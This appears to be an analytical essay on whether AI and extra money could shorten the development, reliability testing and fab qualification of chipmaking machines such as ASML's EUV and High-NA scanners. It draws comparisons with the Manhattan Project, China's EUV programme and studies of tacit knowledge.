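The droplet generator in the EUV source shows how much downtime an unreliable component can cause. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) reports that the generator lasted around 100 hours in 2014 and more than 1,000 hours in 2019. If each replacement had taken 12 hours, replacements would have taken up about 11% of the machine's time in 2014 and a little over 1% in 2019.

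The generator was still one of the two largest causes of lost availability on the NXE:3400B, the model that chipmakers used for the first EUV production. The other was the collector mirror, according to SemiWiki. ASML reduced both losses partly by making maintenance faster. EUV Litho, which organises workshops on the technology, reported after a visit in December 2019 that the next model, the NXE:3400C, had new doors that gave access to the collector. On earlier machines, engineers had to take apart much of the scanner to replace it. Operators could also add solid tin bars on the new model without depressurising the chamber. ASML said that swapping its collector took under eight hours.

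These changes required ingenuity but much less running time than a longer-lived part would have needed. One collector swap is enough to measure how long a swap takes, but a part meant to last 1,500 hours has to run for at least two months to show that it does. A toolmaker that used AI mainly to redesign machines for faster repair could therefore see results fairly soon.

The growing fleet also helped. Chipmakers had 38 EUV machines by the second quarter of 2019, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*. If those machines ran 75% of the time, they would together run for more hours in two weeks than one machine could in a year of nonstop operation. A random fault that occurs on average once every 5,000 operating hours would then appear somewhere in the fleet about once a week. With two prototypes running 75% of the time, it would take almost five months to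 appear.

SemiWiki reported that ASML aimed for availability above 95% with the NXE:3400C. According to Chen, availability ranged from 75% to 95% by the end of the second quarter of 2021. Patel now estimates it at roughly 90%.

High-NA machines are going through the same process now. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* that their average availability was 84% in July 2026, and that ASML wanted 90% in the fourth quarter and 93% in the longer term. Ten machines were running at four customers and had made more than 1.35 million wafer exposures by mid-July, up from about 400,000 by the end of 2025.

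The first High-NA machine reached Intel in December 2023, so High-NA took a little over two and a half years with customers to reach 84% availability. Standard EUV machines had been with customers for about eleven years when their availability ranged from 75% to 95%. High-NA had a head start because it reuses the droplet source and much else from the earlier machines, and ASML has been passing on the diagnostic and maintenance experience it gained with them. An AI system might apply that experience more thoroughly than people can, by checking each fault on the new machines against every repair record from the old ones.

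### AI diagnosis on machines already in fabs

Few measurements of how much AI reduces downtime have been published. The clearest is Applied Materials' figure of 30% faster response times on the machines it monitors. Even if whole repairs became 30% shorter, a machine like NEXX's, which spends about 3% of its time under repair, would gain only about one percentage point of availability. If all of High-NA's 16% downtime in July had come from repairs, and each had been 30% shorter, its availability would have risen to about 88%, still below the year-end target.

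Faster repairs help more on a prototype, because it is out of order much more of the time. A prototype that fails after every 24 hours of running and takes 24 hours to repair runs half the time. Shortening repairs by 30% would raise this to 59%, giving engineers 18% more running hours each month to find the next fault.

Average availability also understates how much a fab benefits from shortening long repairs. INFICON's *Improve Fab Cycle Time by Tracking the Right Equipment Reliability Metrics* shows that, for the same total downtime, a few long repairs delay wafers more than many short ones, because unfinished wafers pile up in front of the machine. In one example, two machines in a group of four were down for the same two days, and wafers spent up to 3.2 days at a step that takes 1.3 hours. ASML is trying to reduce unusually long interruptions on High-NA machines, which often come from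 the faults whose cause is hardest to find. AI would help less with delays caused by waiting for a spare part, unless it had predicted the failure early enough for someone to order the part in time.

Even on machines already in fabs, many kinds of failure are too rare to provide much training data. Over two quarters, NEXX's machines had 123 failures of 65 kinds, and 42 of those kinds occurred only once. An AI system that understood how a machine worked could reason about an unfamiliar fault from the machine's physics, as a good engineer does, but nobody has yet published a test of how well AI does this on a chipmaking machine.

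## How chipmakers qualify a new machine

A reliable machine can still make bad chips, so chipmakers run their own trials before using a new machine in production. Qualification takes a few months for another copy of a familiar model and years for a new type of machine. Some of that time is spent waiting for wafers to pass through the fab, and some results from commercial choices that better engineering would not directly change.

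### From the toolmaker's factory to pilot production

Qualification begins before the machine leaves the toolmaker. In a factory acceptance test, the buyer's engineers watch it run and check the results against the contract. After installation, the two companies test it again in the fab, a step called site acceptance. Van Gerven (2025), in *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*, reports that Intel's test of this scanner required 175 wafers an hour and an overlay of 0.7 nanometres.

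Installing an etcher takes weeks, but installing a scanner takes much longer. Intel's first High-NA scanner left ASML in December 2023 in more than 250 crates. According to Intel's *Press Kit*, installation finished in April 2024, and engineers could then start calibrating the scanner.

A machine that has passed acceptance may still stop for long periods of adjustment or repair. Production trials are impossible until those stops become rarer (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*).

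Engineers next match the new machine to those already doing the same step. They run the same recipe on all of them and adjust the new machine until the results agree. Otherwise, a wafer could go through only one particular machine, and any breakdown of that machine would delay it. If the new machine is the first of its type, the engineers also have to develop a process for it, which means finding recipes, resists and masks that work together.

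Chipmakers then send test wafers through the whole manufacturing process and test the finished chips electrically. They also test how well the chips last. A common industry test runs 77 chips from each of three batches for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 125 °C and raised voltage, and allows no failures. Running a chip for 1,000 hours at 125 °C is equivalent to almost nine years at 55 °C, according to the Arrhenius equation with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts.

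Pilot production, which chipmakers often call risk production, comes last. Intel plans to begin risk production of 14A, its next process generation, in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

Chipmakers rarely publish how long each step takes, so the durations below are rough. Several of the steps overlap.

| Step | Another copy of a familiar model | First machine of a new type | Does the wafer's time in the fab set the pace? |
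|---|---|---|---|
| Factory acceptance | Days to weeks | Weeks to months | No |
| Installation and site acceptance | Weeks for an etcher, about six months for a scanner | 4–12 months | No |
| Matching | 2–8 weeks | 1–3 months | Partly |
| Process development | Little or none | 6–18 months | Partly |
| Test wafers through the whole process | 2–4 months | 6–12 months | Yes |
| Lifetime tests | Often unnecessary | 2–3 months | No, but they need finished chips |
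| Pilot production | Weeks | 6–18 months | Yes |

A wafer of advanced chips typically spends about three months in the fab. Fabs can start new test wafers every day, so they can run many trials at once. But three rounds of trials, each needing the results of the one before, take about nine months even if the analysis takes no time.

Pilot production needs large numbers of wafers because yield varies for many reasons besides the new machine. If yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of five percentage points, detecting a three-point drop at two standard errors would take about 22 wafers on each machine, old and new. Detecting a one-point drop would take about 200 on each.

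### Why chipmakers are cautious

If an advanced wafer sells for $20,000, a batch of 25 is worth half a million dollars. A lasting fall in yield costs far more. If yield fell from 80% to 76% at a fab that makes 50,000 such wafers a month, the fab would lose 5% of its good chips, worth about $50 million a month.

Slow feedback increases the risk. If a new machine damaged 1,000 wafers a day and nobody noticed until the electrical tests two months later, the fab would have 60,000 bad wafers, worth $1.2 billion at that price. Chipmakers therefore send only a small share of their wafers through a new machine at first. Even familiar suppliers can cause heavy losses, as in 2019, when a faulty batch of photoresist ruined so many wafers at TSMC that the company expected to lose about $550 million of revenue in one quarter, though it hoped to recover most of it in the next.

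Once a machine qualifies for a step, it becomes the "tool of record", the model the fab uses for that step whenever it adds capacity. A rival toolmaker then has to offer a large enough improvement to justify repeating the trials. Some customers, such as carmakers, also want to approve changes to the process that makes their chips, which can add months.

Intel has long gone further with a rule it calls Copy Exactly. Its engineers develop a process in one fab, and the other fabs copy its machines, recipes and even details such as the pipes that feed the machines. The rule spares each fab from finding out which differences matter. It also makes the choice of machine hard to reverse, because a change in one fab has to spread to all the others.

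Most chipmakers choose the main machines for a process generation years before production. A toolmaker that misses the choice may have to wait for the next generation, so finishing development earlier may not help unless the machine catches an earlier generation. If a chipmaker starts a new generation every two years and AI shortens a machine's development by six months, the machine would have a one-in-four chance of catching an earlier generation and reaching production two years sooner. Otherwise it would gain nothing. The average saving would still be six months, but a single project would be little help in estimating it.

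### High-NA EUV reaches production

High-NA EUV is the clearest current example. When ASML opened a shared High-NA laboratory with imec in June 2024, it expected volume manufacturing in 2025 or 2026 (ASML, 2024). By December 2025 it was aiming for 2027 or 2028, according to TrendForce's *Intel Completes First 2nd-Gen High-NA EUV Acceptance Testing* (2025). In February 2026 ASML's chief technology officer, Marco Pieters, said the machines were ready for manufacturers to start using. Reuters' *Exclusive-ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026) also reported that chipmakers would still need two to three years of testing and development.

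Intel moved faster, though on a small scale. In July, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reported that Intel was using High-NA for some layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors and already shipping them to customers. The yields matched those from standard EUV machines. Intel had received its first High-NA machine 31 months before the announcement and completed acceptance tests on the EXE:5200B seven months before it.

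Intel reached production so quickly partly because it limited the risk. It had "dual-qualified" the layers, so either type of machine could print them and production could continue if a High-NA machine stopped. The rest of the process, called 18A, was already making chips, so Intel was changing only a few steps. Intel had planned to introduce High-NA with 14A, according to The Next Web's *ASML's $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors*.

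Intel's use of the machine on Panther Lake is a limited form of volume production. ASML's schedule has three phases, according to van Gerven. Chipmakers first do research on the machines, then run one or two layers to test them for volume manufacturing, and finally build their most critical layers around them. Panther Lake fits the second phase best, even though customers are buying the chips. In *Intel turns to next-generation ASML tool to help make its laptop chips*, Cherney expects this work to help Intel learn to use the machine more effectively.

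Intel has done most of the learning so far. ASML (2026) reported in September that Intel had processed more than a million wafers across testing, research and production, and that overlay, throughput and availability were meeting Intel's expectations. Both companies benefit from announcing success, and neither has published the yields.

The memory makers are taking longer. SK Hynix assembled a High-NA machine in September 2025 that it described as the first for mass production, according to DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Introduces Industry's First Commercial High NA EUV*. It is using the machine for development first and wants to use High-NA to make DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2028. Samsung has the same target, according to KSL's *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools*. Micron plans to introduce High-NA two DRAM generations after the one it will start making in late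 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM*.

### Why TSMC waited

TSMC, the largest maker of chips for other companies, has argued for years that standard EUV would remain cheaper than High-NA EUV. In April 2026 it announced two processes that don't use High-NA, N2U for 2028 and A13 for 2029. Techzine's *TSMC* (2026) quotes Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, praising the company's researchers for getting more out of its existing machines.

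TSMC has since spoken more favorably of High-NA. In July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called it "a very good tool", according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– UV's Geopolitical Horizons*. In September ASML (2026) and TSMC jointly announced that TSMC would use High-NA in volume production from 2030. TSMC has not named the process, but van Gerven (2026) points out in *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* that the company had ruled out High-NA for both A12 and A13.

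A High-NA machine costs about $400 million, twice as much as a standard one, and is rated at 175 wafers an hour, against 220 for the standard machine. Its machine cost per exposure is therefore about 2.5 times as high. Counting only that cost, a High-NA exposure must replace three standard ones to pay for itself. Replacing two can be enough if the fab also saves enough etching and deposition steps. The true cost ratio is probably smaller, because ASML rates the standard machine at a lower dose of light. But van Gerven reports that the EXE:5200B reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance testing, which would raise the ratio to 3.3.

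High-NA optics also posed a technical obstacle. They shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so a standard six-inch mask fills only half the usual field, about 430 square millimetres. Laptop processors and memory chips fit into that area, but for the largest AI chips, at around 800 square millimetres, chipmakers would have to join two exposures precisely, which is called stitching. Intel offers stitching to its customers. ASML, TSMC and others are working on 12-inch masks instead, with a pilot line planned for 2031.

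The order of High-NA adoption fits both explanations, since the companies making smaller chips are mostly going first. But the machine was good enough for Intel to sell chips made with it in 2026. If TSMC had begun two to three years of trials then, it could have been ready in 2028 or 2029. TSMC may therefore be choosing to wait for one or two of the four years between Intel's first use and its own planned start, which gives it time to learn from the faults Intel finds. TechInsights describes this as a strategy of letting a competitor take the risk of going first.

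Faster qualification would not shorten that kind of delay, but AI could by making the machine cheaper to use. If High-NA machines ran twice as fast for the same price, an exposure would cost only about 1.3 times as much as a standard one, and it would be worth switching many more layers.

### What could shorten the trials

Engineers already avoid much of the wait by using short loops, in which a wafer goes through only the few steps around the one they are testing. Within days they can check, for example, whether a wire is continuous, but not whether a heating step 300 operations later will damage it. AI might help predict which short-loop results will hold up in the full process, but engineers would need data from finished wafers to train the model and check its predictions.

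Shared pilot lines let chipmakers start qualification work before they have their own machine. The ASML–imec laboratory gave them access to a High-NA prototype 15 months before SK Hynix assembled its machine. Early access could save a lot of time when deliveries are slow. Semiconductor equipment typically arrives 18 months to two years after it is ordered, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). A chipmaker could use those months to choose resists and design masks at a shared laboratory or at a toolmaker's site such as the EPIC Center. It would still have to match the process to its own machine afterwards.

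Fabs usually measure only a sample of their wafers. Virtual metrology saves time by using a model to estimate the results for the rest from the machine's sensor readings, such as pressure and temperature, so engineers can notice a drifting machine within hours. Because the model is trained on past data, it will be least reliable in the early trials of a new type of machine, when engineers would benefit from it most.

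AI could also reduce the number of wafers needed for yield trials. If it could explain half the variance in yield from records of what happened to each wafer, engineers would need about 100 wafers on each machine, instead of 200, to detect a one-point drop. This would save money but little time, because 100 wafers take as long to pass through the fab as 200. AI would save more time by cutting the number of rounds that have to wait for earlier ones.

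Suppose the trials after site acceptance take 30 months: nine for process development, nine for three rounds of full wafers, two for lifetime tests and ten for pilot production. If AI halved process development and made one round of wafers unnecessary, the trials would take 22.5 months, a quarter less. Starting pilot production during the lifetime tests would save another two months, but the chips might have to be scrapped if the tests failed.

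### What chipmakers do when machines are scarce

Chipmakers have accepted more risk when they had to. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, ASML offered "fast shipments", skipping some of the tests in its own factory. Final testing and formal acceptance took place at the customer's site, so the customer could start making wafers sooner. This removed a duplicated step, and the buyers were mostly buying more copies of models they already knew.

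In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of several chipmaking materials, including hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning. Within months, Korean chipmakers were using hydrogen fluoride from other suppliers in some steps, although they had previously had little reason to go through the trials. Chinese chipmakers also became much more willing to try Chinese etching and deposition machines after the United States restricted exports of American ones in October 2022. In both cases, chipmakers became willing to accept a lower yield because they otherwise risked having too little material or too few machines.

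Machines are becoming scarce again. In October 2026, ASML's chief executive said that raising output by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028 would not meet demand. ASML is holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 while it assesses whether customers will be ready for the machines and whether it can supply them. Cost per exposure matters less to a chipmaker that cannot buy enough standard machines. Intel says that qualifying High-NA for some 18A layers has let its existing machines produce more, presumably because the High-NA machines take over some of their work. That gives other chipmakers a reason to qualify High-NA too, although TSMC has kept to its date of 2030.

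Chipmakers are also buying more upgrades for machines they already have. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines was about €400 million above its forecast for the third quarter of 2026, largely because of productivity upgrades, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). An upgraded machine needs some new trials, but the fab already has working recipes, masks and years of results for comparison. If AI helps toolmakers design improvements, those that fit machines already in fabs will probably reach production first.

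Qualification can also slow down when a fab is selling everything it makes, because the fab loses revenue whenever a machine runs test wafers and its most experienced engineers are busy keeping production going. Intel could try High-NA on Panther Lake partly because it could sell the wafers it used for learning.

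## Whether money and more prototypes can buy time

Proponents can argue that a toolmaker with enough money could run slow tests side by side, building several designs at once and keeping the best one. How much time this saves depends on whether each test has to wait for the previous result and whether anyone can supply the extra machines.

### Parallel and dependent tests

Two tests are parallel if engineers could set up both today, and dependent if engineers need the result of one to design the other. For example, a team can try four mirror coatings in the same week, but it has to find a fault before it can design a fix.

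Suppose each prototype of a new light source takes a year to build and test and has a 30% chance of working. A team that builds one at a time needs 3.3 years on average. If it builds four different designs each year, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and the average falls to 1.3 years. The team finishes two years sooner on average but builds 5.3 prototypes instead of 3.3.

This is the best case for parallel work because it assumes that the four designs fail for different reasons. If all four use the same droplet generator and the generator is at fault, they fail together. It also assumes that the slower team learns nothing from its failures, whereas a real team's second prototype should have better odds than its first.

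Money can speed up dependent tests too, but the price rises steeply. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each test has two possible results that lead to different next steps. While the first test runs, the team could build and test both possible follow-ups, then discard one. It would then need three builds to cover two steps. The table shows what happens if the team looks further ahead.

| Steps covered in each round | Rounds needed for ten steps | Total builds |
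|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 22 |
| 5 | 2 | 62 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,023 |

Halving the time requires only 50% more builds. The earlier estimate that EUV development could have gone 1.8 to 2.8 times faster assumed a similar halving. Cutting the time much further soon becomes unaffordable.

Building follow-up prototypes in parallel also requires engineers to foresee the possible results. The team that was stuck at 80 watts did not know what was limiting the EUV source, so it could not have built the right follow-up in advance. Parallel building probably helps most when engineers know the options and only need to find the best one, as with mirror coatings or gas mixtures.

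### What an extra prototype costs

The High-NA machine in the laboratory ASML shares with imec was priced at €350 million, according to The Star's *ASML, Belgium's Imec open laboratory to test newest chip-making tool* (2024).

ASML's gross margin was 54% in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, a €350 million machine would cost about €160 million to make, though an early machine of a new type probably costs more. Ten extra prototypes at €160 million each would cost €1.6 billion. ASML could afford them, since its net income in that quarter alone was €2.9 billion.

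The optics are harder to get. By Patel's count of 18 mirrors per machine, ten prototypes would need 180 mirrors, or 14% of what Zeiss makes for 70 machines. A new optical design would also need new mirror shapes, so ASML could not simply take mirrors from the production line.

Optics supply takes time to adjust, even for a mature design. In 2025 ASML asked Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion scanners (deep ultraviolet machines that print through a film of water) than customers turned out to want. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July 2026 that the year had therefore started "rather weak" and that ASML would catch up in the second half, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

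Prototypes also need people. Rebuilding four machines like the EXE:5200B at once would occupy 1,000 engineers for six months.

These costs are a reason to run parallel tests on parts rather than whole scanners. A light source, for example, can run without the rest of the machine. Etchers and deposition machines cost millions of dollars each, compared with hundreds of millions for a scanner, so a company such as Lam Research can afford many test chambers. Extra spending should therefore save more time on these tools than in lithography.

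### The Manhattan Project's parallel routes

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of paying to save time. One of its two bomb designs needed uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. In 1942 nobody knew which way of separating it would work on a large scale, so the project ended up building plants for three methods at Oak Ridge, Tennessee:

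- In the electromagnetic plant, magnets bent beams of uranium ions, and the lighter ions followed a tighter curve.
- In the gaseous diffusion plant, pumps pushed a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules crossed slightly more often.
- In the thermal diffusion plant, a temperature difference across a thin layer of liquid concentrated the lighter isotope on the hot side.

The project had dropped a fourth method, the centrifuge, in late 1942.

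None of the plants enriched uranium enough on its own, so in 1945 the project ran them in series. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 to a little under 0.9%, gaseous diffusion raised it to several per cent, and the electromagnetic plant took it above 80%. The army had set up the project in August 1942 and had usable bombs three years later. The project spent about $2 billion, more than half of it at Oak Ridge.

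Steps that depended on earlier results still delayed the Manhattan Project. Builders started on the gaseous diffusion plant while chemists were still looking for a barrier that could survive the corrosive gas. In early 1944 the project switched to a new type of barrier, although a factory already had the equipment to make the old one, and the plant did not start enriching uranium until early 1945. Starting construction early saved time, but it did not speed up the barrier research.

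The Manhattan Project could not buy enough copper for its magnets because of wartime shortages, so it borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead. Chip toolmakers have no similar reserve of EUV mirrors to draw on.

The project is an imperfect comparison for chipmaking tools because its three plants all made the same substance, so it could combine their partial successes. A toolmaker with three light sources that each deliver a third of the required power still cannot sell a scanner. The project also needed only enough uranium for a bomb, at almost any price, whereas a scanner has to run for years at a cost chipmakers can bear.

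### China's EUV prototype

China's attempt to build its own EUV machine is the nearest thing to a crash programme in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had finished a prototype early that year by reverse-engineering the company's machines (Reuters text in Daily Sabah, *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips*, 2025). Reuters' sources said the machine, which fills nearly an entire factory floor, was producing EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

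Asia Times reports that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, coordinates a programme of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers, and that two teams are developing EUV light sources in parallel. Other groups salvage parts from older ASML machines and buy restricted components through intermediaries, according to Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips*. Some of Huawei's engineers sleep at work and work in isolated teams with limited phone use. This isolation protects secrets but probably slows the exchange of results, which is much of the benefit of running projects in parallel.

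The official target is to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Those dates are three to five years after the prototype was finished. ASML's prototypes took about two years to get from their first good images to working devices. Those devices were probably much simpler than the chips China wants to make, so the comparison doesn't show that China is slower. But it gives no evidence that a large, well-funded programme has shortened this stage, even though its engineers knew from the start that EUV works and some had helped build the original.

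The main gap in China's EUV machine is its optics. China has struggled to match the precision of Zeiss's mirrors, which leaves the machine less accurate and reliable than Western ones, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. Export controls are part of the reason, since ASML can buy these mirrors and China cannot. Much of the programme's effort therefore goes into reproducing things that already exist elsewhere. A Western crash programme could skip that work and might go faster, but it would have to develop something new, with no finished machine to copy.

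### Start-ups with new light sources

Some start-ups promise new lithography within a few years. xLight, a Californian company chaired by former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, wants to replace the tin plasma that produces EUV light in today's scanners with a free-electron laser, in which an accelerator sends electrons through rows of magnets that make them wiggle and emit EUV light. One laser could supply several of ASML's scanners. In December 2025 the US Department of Commerce signed a letter of intent to provide up to $150 million for a prototype, and xLight aimed to expose its first wafers in 2028.

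xLight avoids developing a scanner, which should save it many years. Accelerators of this kind already work in research laboratories, but xLight had not yet built its prototype when the government announced its support. The source would take up a large building, and a fault in it could stop every scanner it feeds, so a fab would probably need a spare. ASML studied free-electron lasers in the 2010s and stayed with tin.

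Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to print chips with x-rays from a particle accelerator and to start production in its own fabs in 2028. In October 2025 it announced that it had raised $100 million, and it published images of printed features 12 nanometres wide, close to what High-NA machines can print.

The images suggest that the optics and resist can form a fine pattern. They don't show how many wafers an hour the machine could process, how many defects it would leave or how long it would run between failures. ASML's engineers spent most of their time after 2006 on problems of that kind. X-rays also disappointed after ranking first in 1997, when EUV ranked fourth. Substrate's method differs from those of earlier teams, so it may still succeed where they failed, but its $100 million is roughly what ASML spends on research in a week.

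ASML has more money and a working platform, but its dates are later. Even with TSMC and Samsung taking part, it does not expect the larger High-NA masks to be in use before 2033, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML werkt met TSMC en Samsung aan productievere EUV* (2026). If a start-up reached production in 2028, that would be strong evidence of a lot of slack in the established companies' schedules.

### ASML's shorter build time

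The best recent evidence of how much urgency can speed up work comes from ASML's factory. In July 2026 Dassen told reporters that a few quarters earlier ASML had taken about 22 weeks to build an EUV machine, from starting work in the cleanroom to shipping. "We're now looking at bringing that down to 15 to 16 weeks," he said, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*.

Part of the saving would come from testing less. Dassen said that much of the factory work is testing, and ASML is discussing the test protocols with customers, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *ASML breidt productiecapaciteit uit om aan grote vraag te voldoen*. He sees room to shorten the protocols without lowering quality. The fast shipments during the 2021 chip shortage saved time in a similar way.

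This partly supports the proponents. A physical process that looked fixed at 22 weeks could shrink by almost a third once customers were impatient enough, and ASML found most of the saving without a new invention. But the tests ASML can drop rarely find anything because it has built the same design many times. Engineers test a prototype to find out what is wrong with it, so they can skip far fewer tests.

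The other part of ASML's plan works against development. TNW reports that ASML is reorganising its cleanroom cabins, the enclosed spaces in which it builds machines, to use all the space for production rather than R&D.

Shorter build times alone do not seem enough to reach the output ASML has in view. The company sold about 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. At 22 weeks each, it would have had about 19 under construction at any time. If each took 16 weeks, it could build about 60 a year in the same 19 places. ASML (2026) expects to ship about 65 this year, and two further 30% increases would take that to about 110 in 2028. Even at 16 weeks each, 110 machines a year would need about 34 places. The chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July that all these increases would come from ASML's existing space.

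New space will take longer. ASML broke ground on a second campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, and the first phase is due by 2029, according to IO+'s *ASML breaks ground on a 20,000-worker Eindhoven campus* (2026). Before that, ASML needed a nitrogen permit from the province, and the city had to acquire land from nine owners, three of whom had not accepted its offer.

Until then, anyone who wants more EUV prototypes has to compete with chipmakers for cabins, parts and engineers. *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that ASML is looking at adding perhaps a dozen more machines because even 110 would not meet demand. Fouquet said in October that suppliers, including Zeiss, were not limiting production. This is evidence against Patel's view that the optics hold back production, at least at these volumes, and it makes ASML's own space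 and build time more important.

An AI boom brings in money for more prototypes, but it also raises the cost of each one, because a prototype takes up a cabin where ASML could build a machine that sells for $200 million. In 2026 ASML chose to build machines for customers. A government or a group of chipmakers could pay it to put prototypes first, much as Intel, Samsung and TSMC funded EUV development in 2012, but each prototype would then delay some customer's machine.

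### What AI would add

When analysis is easy, engineers can find more designs that deserve a test, which makes parallel testing more worthwhile. ASML (2026) reports that its engineers used AI to explore more than 12,000 designs while taking cost and manufacturability into account. It doesn't say which components the designs were for or how many it built.

With so many candidates and so few prototypes, the main benefit of AI is a better choice of what to build. In the earlier example, suppose AI raised each prototype's chance of working from 30% to 60%. A team building one prototype a year would then need 1.7 years and 1.7 prototypes on average. Building four of the old designs a year was not much faster, at 1.3 years, and took 5.3 prototypes. Building two of the better designs a year would cut the average to 1.2 years. Where mirrors and cabins are scarce, improving the odds may be a cheaper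 way to save time than building more machines.

AI can also increase the number of tests each machine completes. In early pilots with Mistral, ASML's AI diagnostics identified certain faults more than 70% faster than before, with the same accuracy as engineers. In the earlier example of a reliability test with eight failures, cutting diagnosis time by 70% would shorten the test from 175 days to about 119. Each machine could then complete almost 50% more tests a year in the same cleanroom space. However, the pilots covered known machines, and faults on a prototype are often new.

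AI could also help with planning. Ten teams working in parallel form 45 pairs that may need to exchange results, more than managers can follow. An AI system that read every team's data could tell one team that another had already ruled out its idea, and could stop a weak design before it used up more parts. It could also help with shortages. Jacobs, in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*, points out that a single missing component can stall the final assembly of an EUV machine, and ASML's senior managers now hold regular check-ins with suppliers to prevent this. With several prototypes under way, the system could assign a scarce part to the machine whose next test mattered most and find other work for the teams that had to wait.

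Better planning would help most in a programme that already had many prototypes. A new EUV machine developed over the next few years would more realistically have two or three, and engineers can plan those reasonably well themselves.

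## Hands-on knowledge and whether AI systems could acquire it

An AI system that planned tests or chose a toolmaker's next prototype would need to know what the engineers know, and some of that is not in any document. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such skill tacit knowledge. His short version was that people know more than they can tell. Riding a bicycle is an everyday example. Most people can do it, few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride by reading out a list of instructions, as Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

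Toolmakers rely on hands-on skill at several points. Patel calls the production of Zeiss's mirrors "quite artisanal". Someone also has to align the mirrors, a step that went badly wrong in Kinoshita's first set-up. Field engineers then have to get each scanner working again after taking it apart for shipping.

### A laser that nobody could build from the literature

Tacit knowledge spreads mainly through personal contact, as the sociologist Harry Collins found in *The TEA Set* (1974). He studied the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five North American laboratories that helped pass on the technique.

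Nobody he spoke to had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had moved staff between the two laboratories. The help had to come from people who had built one themselves. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

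One detail the articles left out was that the lead to the laser's top electrode had to be short. The capacitor was big and heavy, so a scientist working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. That made the lead too long, and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, Collins explains in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*.

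Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

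The missing information was about ordinary things, such as the length of a lead. An AI system that simulated the whole apparatus might have found the inductance problem without visiting anyone, but only if its model included the leads. The laser's own developers did not always know which details mattered. One scientist told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the improved version worked.

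Missing tacit knowledge delayed another result for much longer. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire (Collins, 2001). Physicists were considering sapphire mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors, so they badly wanted to know whether the Russians were right. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) reports that the failures to reproduce the result led to mistrust. Western physicists succeeded only after researchers from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other's laboratories.

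### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, examine a much larger project, the atomic bomb. Copying the bomb took longer than inventing it, which suggests that drawings and physics textbooks were not enough. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to build its copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also set out to copy the design, with the help of scientists who had worked on it, and took five years.

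Fuchs's information saved the Soviet team some work by making it confident enough to try fewer approaches in parallel. But the team still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, according to the version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Most of the difficulties in both countries were practical engineering problems, such as casting parts without flaws.

The researchers also interviewed American weapons designers, who by the 1980s had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code. The designers said they still needed judgement to decide which of a program's results to trust. A new designer with a background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

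This evidence has weaknesses, which MacKenzie acknowledges. Each country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that newcomers lacked essential skills. Some of the designers also had a reason to stress the importance of judgement, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests.

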